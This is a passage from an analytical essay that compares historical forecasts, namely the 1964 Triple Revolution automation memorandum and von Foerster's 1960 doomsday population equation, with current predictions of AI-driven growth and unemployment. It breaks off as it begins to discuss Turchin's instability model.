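Events will only partly settle this. If there is no explosion by then, Erdil's 20% earns a Brier score of 0.04, and a forecast of 55% earns 0.30. If there is one, the scores are 0.64 and 0.20. Either way, both men will have given substantial probability to the outcome that did not happen. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz similarly advises people to prepare for both a chaotic 2027 and a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

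Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and schools, automated research could advance faster than institutions can adapt, as it does in *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes happen inside one company. Employment and productivity statistics from 2026 are almost no use for predicting this, because they would look the same whether or not an explosion in AI research was about to happen.

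### Which definitions of a new era were met

Whether a new era had begun by December 2026 depends on how "new era" is defined. The table lists definitions roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

| Definition | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity uses AI every week | ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 | Yes, by about the end of 2025 |
| AI makes major discoveries | Proofs of long-open problems | Yes, in 2026 |
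| A large profession works in a new way | Programmers delegate whole tasks to agents | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |
| Half of American workers use AI in their jobs | 41% in November 2025 | Not by that date |
| Most American firms use AI | About 24% in autumn 2026 | No |
| Unemployment passes 10% | 4.0% in November 2026 | No |
| The economy grows by more than 5% a year for two years | About 2% in 2025 | No |
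| The average working week falls below 30 hours | 34.4 hours in November 2026 | No |

The definitions met between 2024 and 2026 concern capability, the number of users and a single profession. Those that require a change in most people's work or in the economy have not been met, and several are far from it. The shares of workers and firms using AI are still rising and could meet two more definitions within a few years without any abrupt change.

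Forecasters who chose 2024 did worse than those who chose 2025 or 2026, since none of these thresholds was crossed that year. The ones that have been crossed also came at different times and for different groups. A programmer in San Francisco could reasonably say that a new era began in the winter of 2025–26, when agents began finishing work that used to take days, but a hotel worker who lost a job in November 2026 had little reason during the same years to think that AI had changed the economy.

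## The 1964 warning that automation would end the link between work and income

In 1964 *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum by a group of American writers, academics and activists, warned that machines would soon produce nearly everything with few workers, so people could no longer rely on jobs for their incomes. The group said a new era had begun and thought the employment figures already showed it.

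### The memorandum and its signers

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the pamphlet edition listed 35. They included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed broadly but not entirely; Michael Harrington, who had written a famous book on American poverty; and James Boggs, who worked in the car industry in Detroit. Only two of the 35 gave computers or automation as their field.

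Two of the three revolutions were the worldwide demand for human rights and nuclear weapons, which had made war useless for settling disputes. The third, and the memorandum's main subject, was "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. An ordinary automatic machine repeats one operation until a worker resets it. In a cybernated factory, instruments would send the results to a computer, which would adjust the machines itself.

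The covering letter said the changes would force radical measures "in the very near future", but the memorandum set no deadline. It dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960 and denied that the new society was three or four generations away.

### The argument, premise by premise

The committee's case for a guaranteed income runs as follows:

1. Machines guided by computers can produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour.
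2. Machines are gaining skills faster than many people can.
3. Demand cannot grow fast enough to give the displaced workers new jobs.
4. Most people can buy things only because they, or someone in their family, have a job.
5. Society must therefore give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they work.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution gave figures for most of this. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. The Secretary of Labor had said that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high-school graduate, while his department expected up to 30% of students to drop out of high school. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% since 1960, and the committee thought that the official count of four million unemployed left out at least another four million. It estimated that private industry had created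 only 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–1962 on its own.

The committee argued that automation would cause a spiral of job losses because people's income depended on their jobs. Workers who lost their jobs would buy less, so factories would sell less and lay off more workers, leaving people poor while machines sat idle. A guaranteed income would break the spiral and replace unemployment insurance and welfare. The committee hoped that people would then spend their time on teaching, learning and other activities that earn no profit.

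For the transition, the committee proposed training 100,000 extra teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, and building up to a million cheap homes a year. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald objected in a footnote that these measures were better suited to the old economy, because they expected machines to take the new conventional jobs too. In *Beyond Automation* (1964), the socialist magazine Monthly Review accepted the committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could not solve the problem.

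The evidence was weaker than it looked because the business cycle affected both sets of figures. The three years of fast productivity growth followed a recession, and in a recovery firms usually produce more with the staff they already have. The job figures ran from 1957, when unemployment was 4.3%, to 1962, when it was 5.5%. Job creation looks poor when measured from near the top of a business cycle to a lower point, with or without automation.

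### The commission's reply

Johnson had proposed a commission on automation two weeks before the memorandum, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964). Congress approved the commission that summer. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

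In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that productivity was about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% over the previous 35 years, but outside farming the growth rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission called this a real acceleration but not a sharp break.

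The commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. If workers produce 2.8% more per hour each year and the labour force grows by 1.9%, the economy can produce about 4.7% more, or 4.3% if average hours fall by 0.4%. Unemployment rises when spending grows more slowly than this and falls when it grows faster. Output grew by 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have kept unemployment from rising. A government could close a gap of that size by cutting taxes or spending more.

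After the 1964 tax cut increased spending, unemployment fell in 1965 from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made poorly educated people unemployable, the extra spending should have led firms to compete for graduates and left everyone else idle. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers put the workers they find most attractive at the front and reach the back only when they need many people. Education and racial discrimination affect a person's place in the queue, while total spending mostly determines how far down it employers go.

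The commission accepted that technology destroyed particular jobs, sometimes with terrible results for the people who held them, but wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It recommended keeping demand strong, improving training and initially creating about 500,000 public jobs for people whom employers passed over.

In its report, the commission called for an income floor for people who could not or should not work, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury pays people whose incomes fall below a set level. It justified this by the country's growing wealth, and said explicitly that fear of technology was not the reason. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) go further than the report when they write, in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, that the commission wanted a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through a wave of automation.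 President Nixon later proposed a limited income floor for families, but the proposal failed in the Senate after passing the House of Representatives.

### The figures for 1964 to 1974

The employment figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*. The productivity figures, for output per hour in the business sector, come from the Economic Report of the President's *Changes in productivity and related data, business sector, 1959-2006* (2007).

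| Year | Unemployment | People employed | Share of people aged 16 and over employed | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69.3 million | 55.7% | 3.4% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 71.1 million | 56.2% | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 72.9 million | 56.9% | 4.1% |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 74.4 million | 57.3% | 2.2% |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 75.9 million | 57.5% | 3.4% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 million | 58.0% | 0.5% |
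| 1970 | 4.9% | 78.7 million | 57.4% | 2.0% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 79.4 million | 56.6% | 4.1% |
| 1972 | 5.6% | 82.2 million | 57.0% | 3.2% |
| 1973 | 4.9% | 85.1 million | 57.8% | 3.0% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 86.8 million | 57.8% | −1.6% |

Between 1964 and 1974, the number of people with jobs grew by 17.5 million, or 25%. Unemployment was slightly higher in 1974 than in 1964, but the labour force had grown by almost 19 million as the baby boomers left school and more women sought paid work. Private payrolls grew from about 49 million people to about 64 million. The committee had expected almost no new private jobs if cybernation spread to services.

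Productivity is the better test, because machines cannot replace workers on a large scale without raising output per remaining hour of work. Productivity growth averaged 4% from 1961 to 1963, according to later official data, and the committee expected it to speed up. Instead, it averaged 2.5% from 1964 to 1974. According to BLS's *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009), the slowdown that began in the early 1970s lasted until 1995. Unemployment jumped to 8.5% in 1975, in a recession that followed a steep rise in oil prices. Output per hour had fallen the year before, whereas automation would have raised it.

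The growth of the armed forces during the Vietnam War can explain only part of the fall in unemployment after 1964. The armed forces grew by about 860,000 between 1964 and 1968, and counting all of those extra soldiers as unemployed would raise the 1968 rate from 3.6% to 4.6%, still below the 1964 rate. The signers could still have credited the war, since they had warned that only military and space spending was holding unemployment down. War spending did also create civilian jobs, but this supports the commission's argument that more spending of any kind would put people to work. By 1973 the armed forces were smaller than in 1964, and unemployment was 4.9%.

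The committee was partly right about who would suffer. It predicted that unemployment among Black Americans would not fall substantially. The rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to 6.4% in 1969, but was back near 10% by 1974. The committee also thought that discouraged people were leaving the labour force unnoticed. The share of all adults working or looking for work rose from 58.7% to 61.3%, but women accounted for the rise, and the share among men fell by about two points.

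The commission also erred by assuming 3% unemployment in its projections for 1975, because it did not believe that the public or politicians would again allow demand to grow slowly. Its forecast of farm employment, which depended more on technology, was close to the actual figure (3.5 million versus 3.4 million).

### Why people kept finding work

Machines did replace many workers. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining employment fell by 46% in seven years. Railways and lumber companies also needed fewer workers. Deming and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since 1880 and found that the period from 1940 to 1970 was more disruptive than the late nineteenth century. The memorandum therefore appeared during a real upheaval in employment, though most of the machines responsible were tractors, cotton pickers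 and mining equipment rather than computers.

Whether a machine reduces employment in an industry depends on how much more the industry sells. Farm output per hour grew by 5.7% a year after the war, but farm output grew by only 1.4%, because people do not eat much more when food becomes cheaper. Hours of farm work therefore fell by about 4% a year. In the chemical industry, productivity also rose quickly, but sales rose faster, so firms hired more people. Families that spent less of their income on food could buy more of other things, including education and medical care, which still needed many workers.

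Computers of the 1960s could do only work that a programmer had reduced to explicit instructions. They could calculate a payroll or control a chemical process, but not tidy a bedroom, calm a class of six-year-olds or understand a customer's complaint, because nobody could write down all the rules people follow when they do these things. Cappelli (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, recalls that the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots taking over housework. The exhibits then moved to Disney World, where they presented the same prediction for another 30 years.

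Computers were also expensive. In April 1964 IBM announced its System/360 computers at a rent of at least $2,700 a month, about what a factory worker earned in six months. The commission's studies found that a major discovery typically took about 14 years to reach small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. Any technology that could transform employment by the mid-1970s would therefore have been visibly on its way to market by 1966.

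New occupations absorbed many of the people who would once have worked on farms or in mines. The commission listed office-machine workers and electronics technicians among the growing occupations. It also listed teachers, whose numbers grew for reasons that had little to do with technology. Deming and colleagues cite research that matched patents with new job titles in the census. It found that from 1940 to 1980, inventions often replaced factory workers, but office inventions more often helped clerks do additional work.

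Factory and manual jobs did decline, from about 40% of employment in 1960 to 20% by 2010, so the committee was right about the direction of change in this part of the economy. But the decline took 50 years, and most people who would once have done such work found other jobs.

### Which reasons still apply to language models

Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION* describes the memorandum as almost exactly the conversation AI companies are having today. Its author thinks the 1964 experts were badly wrong, but adds that anyone who uses coding agents will find it hard to believe that nothing profound is changing. That impression is weak evidence, since the memorandum's signers were also convinced they were living through a break with the past. A better test is whether the conditions that kept people employed after 1964 still hold.

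The limit on what machines could do has weakened most. Deming and colleagues contrast older software, which follows a script, with AI that infers unwritten rules from examples. A language model can draft a polite answer to a complaint although nobody has specified what politeness is. AI can therefore attempt parts of nearly every office job, including much of the clerical and professional work that expanded after 1964. Physical jobs remain better protected, as Cappelli's housework robots illustrate.

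Slow adoption still offers a good deal of protection, but less than it did in 1964. The advocacy group ARI (2025) cites surveys by the consultancy McKinsey in which the share of businesses regularly using generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to over 70% in July 2024. The Census Bureau's figure is much lower, at about 24% of American firms using any AI in autumn 2026, so McKinsey's respondents were probably unusually keen on AI. Even so, a firm can now try AI for the price of a monthly subscription, whereas in 1964 it had to rent a computer, which cost as much as several employees. Redesigning the firm's work around AI still takes years.

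People whose software or legal advice becomes cheaper will still buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. But the commission assumed that producing more would require more hours of human work. If AI raised output per hour by 10% a year, spending would have to grow by at least 10% a year to keep employment steady. A government could increase spending that quickly, but the spending would not create jobs if AI systems did the additional work. Theobald and Boggs made this objection in their footnote. They were wrong about the machines of 1964, but their reasoning would be right for machines that could learn new jobs as fast as people.

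Whether new occupations appear quickly enough depends on the same thing. A firm that introduced computers in 1970 needed programmers because computers could not program themselves. AI agents may also need people to supervise them, but perhaps only until the agents can supervise one another. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* calls whether AI assists or replaces workers a moving target, because the technology is changing while workers adapt to it. Growth in an occupation is therefore less reassuring than it was in the 1960s, when an electronics technician could expect decades of work.

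History still favours the sceptics, because mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, as The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) points out. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* agrees that technology has not reduced the overall demand for labour in modern times, but warns that this does not guarantee good jobs or good wages. Everyone could have work and still become poorer if data centres drove up the price of land and energy. The 1964 debate mostly overlooked this possibility because both sides argued about the number of jobs.

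In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, Pethokoukis (2026) sees another parallel, which is that fear of automation is again rising while unemployment is low. The parallel is inexact because unemployment was above 5% in early 1964, and people then regarded that as a serious problem. The committee was trying to explain a real shortage of jobs, but it blamed machines that could not have caused it. AI is much more capable than those machines, but national unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026.

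The commission's test could also help explain the fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. In 1965 a general rise in spending brought the least educated back into work, which showed that machines had not made them unemployable. If demand for software rises strongly and firms start hiring junior programmers again, high interest rates and earlier overhiring were probably the main causes of the fall. If firms meet the extra demand without hiring more of them, AI is the more likely cause.

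## The 1960 equation that gave 13 November 2026 as its end date

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had since the time of Christ, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The three University of Illinois researchers used almost 2,000 years of population estimates, a much longer record than the few years of employment figures the 1964 committee used. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, but in the 1970s and 1980s the equation had predicted world population better than most demographers did. Later writers have applied similar mathematics to economic growth and AI.

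### Growth that speeds itself up

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors began with the textbook rule for growth. If N is the population, t is the date and a is the yearly growth rate (births minus deaths, per person), then

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, so the population levels off along an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. More people can form larger coalitions against nature and improve their living conditions, so a may rise with N. They wrote this as

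a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants that they estimated from the data.

The case of k = 1 is the easiest to follow. The growth rate is then proportional to the population, so a population twice as large grows at twice the rate and adds four times as many people a year. It follows that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that does this reaches zero on a particular date, and as 1/N approaches zero, N approaches infinity. For any positive k, the solution is

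N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of infinity and K is another constant. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls this exponential growth, but an exponential model could not have produced a date at all.

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the values that fitted them best:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
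- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7%. In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the end date, and dividing K by 66.87 to the power of 0.99 gives 2.8 billion people.

The same constants give a doubling time of (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t). With k = 0.990, the first factor is 0.504, so the population always doubles in about half the time remaining. From 1960, the next doubling takes 34 years and the one after that takes 17. The paper gives the factor as 0.445, which does not match its formula and would make the first doubling four years too short.

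The researchers also applied the equation to the past. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population estimates he could have had, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also found that the equation gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How firmly the data fixed the date

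The margin of error is 5.5 years either way, from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so naming a day was a joke. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) attributes the date to his birthday, though IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the 1960 paper does not give this reason. The equation's end date, 2026.87, is given to a hundredth of a year, which is just under four days. A fit would land on the days around his birthday by chance only about once in 100 times, so he may have adjusted the result slightly.

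The real uncertainty was much larger than 5.5 years, because a later date with a slightly higher k gives nearly the same curve over the years with data. Yakovenko describes a study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 using end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best values of k were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, respectively. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page that lets readers adjust the curve, suggests trying 2100 with k = 1.17, which also fits reasonably well.

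There may be no end date. *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, fits population since 1700 with a hyperbola and then with an exponential of an exponential. The second curve rises extremely fast but is finite at every date. Choosing a hyperbola therefore assumes that there is an end date, and the calculation only determines when it falls.

The oldest estimates were also doubtful. The equation gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while most modern estimates lie between 170 million and 300 million. If the population started higher and reached the same number in 1960, growth must have been slower for most of the period and then accelerated more sharply than a single hyperbola allows.

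### The equation against the census

The table compares the equation with the United Nations' current population estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 55% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 times the actual figure |
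| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 times the actual figure |

For three decades, the equation's only error was to underestimate the population. Demographers' standard projections were less accurate. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that these projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the population's fall below the equation's curve at about 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still above the curve in 1994, but the difference between the two was tiny in those years. Willms found that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

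Total population was a poor test of the model, however, because it changes slowly. The model's distinctive claim is that the growth rate keeps rising. The equation implies growth of 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, as IBTimes UK reports, and was down to about 1.8% by 1980. Anyone who compared growth rates in 1980 could have seen that the model's mechanism had failed, although its population totals would still seem accurate for another decade. Similarly, a forecast that AI progress will speed up further progress should be judged on whether the pace is rising, as well as on the level reached.

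### Why growth slowed

People began having fewer children, and the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. IBTimes UK lists the usual explanations, including easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that when people found ways to support a larger population, the population would grow, which had been broadly true for most of history. In the twentieth century, families that became richer increasingly spent the money on things other than having more children.

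The curve would have failed soon afterwards even without this change. At the 1960 birth rate of roughly 35 births a year per 1,000 people, the population could not grow by more than 3.5% a year even if nobody died. The equation requires faster growth than that from about 1998, and in its last year it requires the population to more than double, which is biologically impossible. A real positive feedback can still run into a limit that does not appear in the historical data because growth had never come close to it before.

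In his update, Yakovenko finds that 1/N fell in nearly a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030, and then bent away from that line. He replaces the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The population has already reached about 8.3 billion, although part of the difference arises because he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's curve describes the past well, but his formula is symmetrical, so it makes the population fall as steeply as it rose. Like von Foerster's forecast, his leaves out people's decisions about having children.

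### How seriously von Foerster meant it

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would become infinite in 66 years, and that he was using the equation to get attention. The paper by von Foerster and colleagues ends by proposing that people, who control so much of their environment, could build a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, by cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned taxes on larger families, which others had suggested, and emigration into space, provided that nobody was allowed back.

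The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that an early version of the paper had humanity "choke" to death, which the researchers changed to "squeezed" (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never admitted in print that any of it was a joke. When the journal *Science* sent him a reply it planned to publish, he wrote a withering answer, then learned at the last minute that the letter was itself a joke and rewrote his response.

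Other people took the equation literally. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science to call the work ridiculous. Textbooks cited it for decades, usually at face value. SciTechDaily reports that in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it to persuade a Canadian parliamentary committee that farmers needed pesticides.

The argument about von Foerster's intentions resumed shortly before the date. Birchenall's essay in Science treated the 1960 paper as a forecast and argued that it failed because von Foerster had mistaken the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the discussion at the end of the paper shows he never expected a doomsday in 2026, and that his real subject was how a population might regulate itself. The 1960 paper supports Rocha on von Foerster's intentions,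 but Birchenall's criticism still applies to readers who took the curve at face value.

### Forecasts meant to prevent what they predict

The birth rate halved, as the three researchers had recommended, and the disaster did not happen. MacEachern comes close to saying that the warning worked. He suggests that von Foerster may have been betting that women who were free to manage their own bodies would steer humanity away from disaster, and that if so, von Foerster was proved right.

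A warning has averted a disaster only if people acted because of it and the disaster would otherwise have happened. The first condition is doubtful here, because few couples can have chosen a smaller family because of a paper in Science, and birth rates also fell in countries where hardly anyone had heard of a population crisis. Some governments did act on such fears. Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, applied control theory, a field closely related to cybernetics, to population forecasts and helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980. But the average number of children per Chinese woman had already fallen from almost six to under three during the 1970s.

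The second condition fails for the headline prediction of an infinite population, which was never possible, but holds for a more modest version. If growth had stayed at 2% a year after 1960, there would now be about 11 billion people, almost three billion more than there are. "Population will grow very fast unless birth rates fall" was a good forecast, but it would have attracted less attention than doomsday, which Walt Kelly drew a comic strip about.

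Strictly speaking, the paper's prediction was conditional, since its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it had before. A conditional forecast can't be given a Brier score when its condition isn't met. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts similarly depend on nobody slowing AI development. Forecasters who want to prevent something can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one if people act and one if they don't, and a date by which the action would have to be visible. Otherwise they can claim success even if the disaster never happens, by saying that their warning prevented it.

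### One curve or several: Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel

Economists later explained the mechanism in terms of ideas. One person's invention can help everyone, so a larger population benefits from more inventions. In 1993 Michael Kremer tested this with a natural experiment, the separation of several populations by rising seas at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the larger land masses should have ended up more densely populated, and by 1500 they had. Europe, Asia and Africa together had the highest density, followed by the Americas and then Australia. This is better evidence for the feedback than a good fit to a curve, although the continents also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

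In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reading of the long record. He fitted two million years of growth in world output with a sequence of exponentials, which he called growth modes, so that the growth rate stays roughly steady for long periods and then jumps. By his later round figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Since each mode had grown roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before, Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" another jump within a century, to an economy that doubles in a matter of days.

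If growth follows a hyperbola, people should see it speed up for generations before the end, so a long slowdown counts against the hyperbola. On Hanson's account, the growth rate is steady between jumps and the next jump could come with little warning, so a slowdown means little and his forecast is harder to refute. His forecast rests on two transitions, just as Leyden's 80-year cycle rested on two gaps. Growth sped up about 280-fold in one transition and 60-fold in the other. Applied to a doubling time of 15 years, those ratios give a new doubling time of three weeks to three months.

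In a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman returned to the single hyperbolic curve and added random shocks, so that his model produced a range of possible futures. When he fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. He took the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might either explode or collapse. Some versions of the model did collapse when he added natural resources that can run out. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

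Later that year Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, challenged the data. Historians estimated the world's population and output in periods such as 5000 BC from scattered evidence and often filled the gaps by assuming smooth growth, so a smooth curve through the numbers partly reflects that assumption. Estimates are reasonably dependable only for the last few centuries, which contain one large acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution, followed by several decades in which growth did not speed up. Garfinkel concluded that a one-off change explains this about as well as a law of ever-faster growth, so economic history provides little reason to expect another explosion in growth. He left open whether AI might cause one anyway.

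Yakovenko admires the 1960 paper, but his work seems to strengthen Garfinkel's case. Using current population estimates, he could not fit one hyperbola to all of history. He needed an exponential up to about 3000 BC, a slowly accelerating curve until about 1700, and a much steeper one after that. If the pattern before 1700 had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Birchenall describes the opposite error. Someone in 200 BC who extended the growth of the first farming societies would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Both errors are to be expected if history consists of separate periods, each with its own pace.

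The same question applies to METR's time horizons for AI, over a much shorter period. Their recent speed-up could be the start of a hyperbola, or one steady trend may have replaced another, and two growth rates are not enough to tell which.

### Whether AI could restore the feedback

In 2019, Scott Alexander connected von Foerster's equation with AI. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling time fell for thousands of years and was on course to reach zero early in the twenty-first century. Alexander wrote that the singularity "got cancelled" when the doubling time stopped falling around 1960.

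Alexander explains this with a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. The Industrial Revolution partly replaced people with machines, which can do the work of many labourers but, as he says of tractors, can't invent anything. Then birth rates fell, and more wealth no longer reliably produced more inventors. AI could restore the loop if money buys computers, the computers run AI researchers, and their discoveries make more money. Alexander thinks this could happen even with AI not much smarter than people, because the number of researchers would no longer depend on how fast humans reproduce.

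His graph is weaker than his explanation. It plots dates as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. When one reader redrew it with 2050 and 2100 in place of 2020, the latest points bunched together so closely that a straight line roughly fit them. The break around 1960 is real in the population figures, but the graph exaggerates the same break in economic growth. Garfinkel's doubts about the early data also apply.

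The explanation depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Suppose that each doubling of technology lets the world run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long (1.5 divided by 2). If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 15, the one after that about 11, and so on. The total never passes 80 years, so growth follows a hyperbola. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and growth slows even though AI does all the research.

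Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured this difficulty in 2020. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but the chips had improved so much that each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. Each doubling of productivity in the American economy as a whole needed more than eight times as much research as the last. By this simple rule, a loop confined to something like chip design would accelerate, but a loop through the whole economy would not. The rule leaves out investment, which could increase the number of AI researchers faster than technology improves, and experiments that take a fixed time however many researchers there are. People who expect an explosion usually have AI software in mind and assume that it behaves more like chips than like the rest of the economy.

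Restoring the loop would not bring back the old end date either. Any new acceleration would start from the present, and its pace would depend on chips, factories and power stations. Von Foerster estimated his constants from human births and deaths, so they contain no information about any of these.

### The singularity on a Tuesday

In February 2026 the blogger Pedersen (2026) made fun of AI forecasts in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. The post used a hyperbola and five measures of AI progress to calculate the date of the singularity to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034, and included a countdown. The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

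Pedersen first looked for the single end date that best fitted all five series, but the fit kept improving as the date moved further away. A hyperbola that ends in the very distant future is almost a straight line, and straight lines suited most of the data. Pedersen then tested each series separately for an end date that fitted better than earlier or later ones. Only the series on papers about emergence had one, so it alone set the date. Removing it sends the date to the edge of whatever range the program searches, while removing any other series leaves the date unchanged. The series on Copilot's share has only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable constants fits perfectly. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same end date, to the millisecond.

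Even the one series that seems to have an end date may not have one. The test compares a hyperbola only with a straight line, not with an exponential. Exponential growth also curves upwards, and the hyperbola that matches its curvature ends about 2.9 doubling times after the middle of the data. If the number of papers doubled every three years, the method would put a singularity roughly nine years after the midpoint. Researchers also take up fashionable words and later drop them, so the count will probably follow an S-curve.

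Pedersen acknowledges most of this among the essay's jokes. The four measures of machines and their use rose in roughly straight lines, while the number of people writing about surprises in AI accelerated, so Pedersen concludes that humans, rather than machines, are approaching a singularity. The straight lines do not show that AI was improving slowly. For example, MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and Pedersen had already put the price series on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth.

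## Peter Turchin's forecast of American unrest around 2020

In early 2010 *Nature* asked a number of scientists what they expected from the coming decade. Peter Turchin, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut who had moved into history, replied in a short letter that the decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. Riots had been getting rarer there for decades, so he was forecasting a reversal, whereas von Foerster's equation had extended a centuries-long rise. After the unrest of 2020, journalists such as Hogg (2024) described Turchin as the academic who had predicted it ten years in advance.

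Turchin had spent years studying how historical states rise and collapse, and people at his talks kept asking where America was in its cycle. He recalled in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (2020) that he began collecting American data around 2006, and that by 2010 the results scared him. He had no room in his 2010 letter to *Nature* for the model behind the forecast, which he published in 2013.

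### The stress index

The model comes from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed in a study of the English Civil War and other revolutions. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in that researchers can measure the pressure that builds over decades but cannot predict the trigger that releases it.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula for the pressure. (Andrey Korotayev, a researcher in Moscow, works on the same theory.) They multiply three quantities to get a political stress indicator, Ψ:

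Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Part | Formula | Symbols | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
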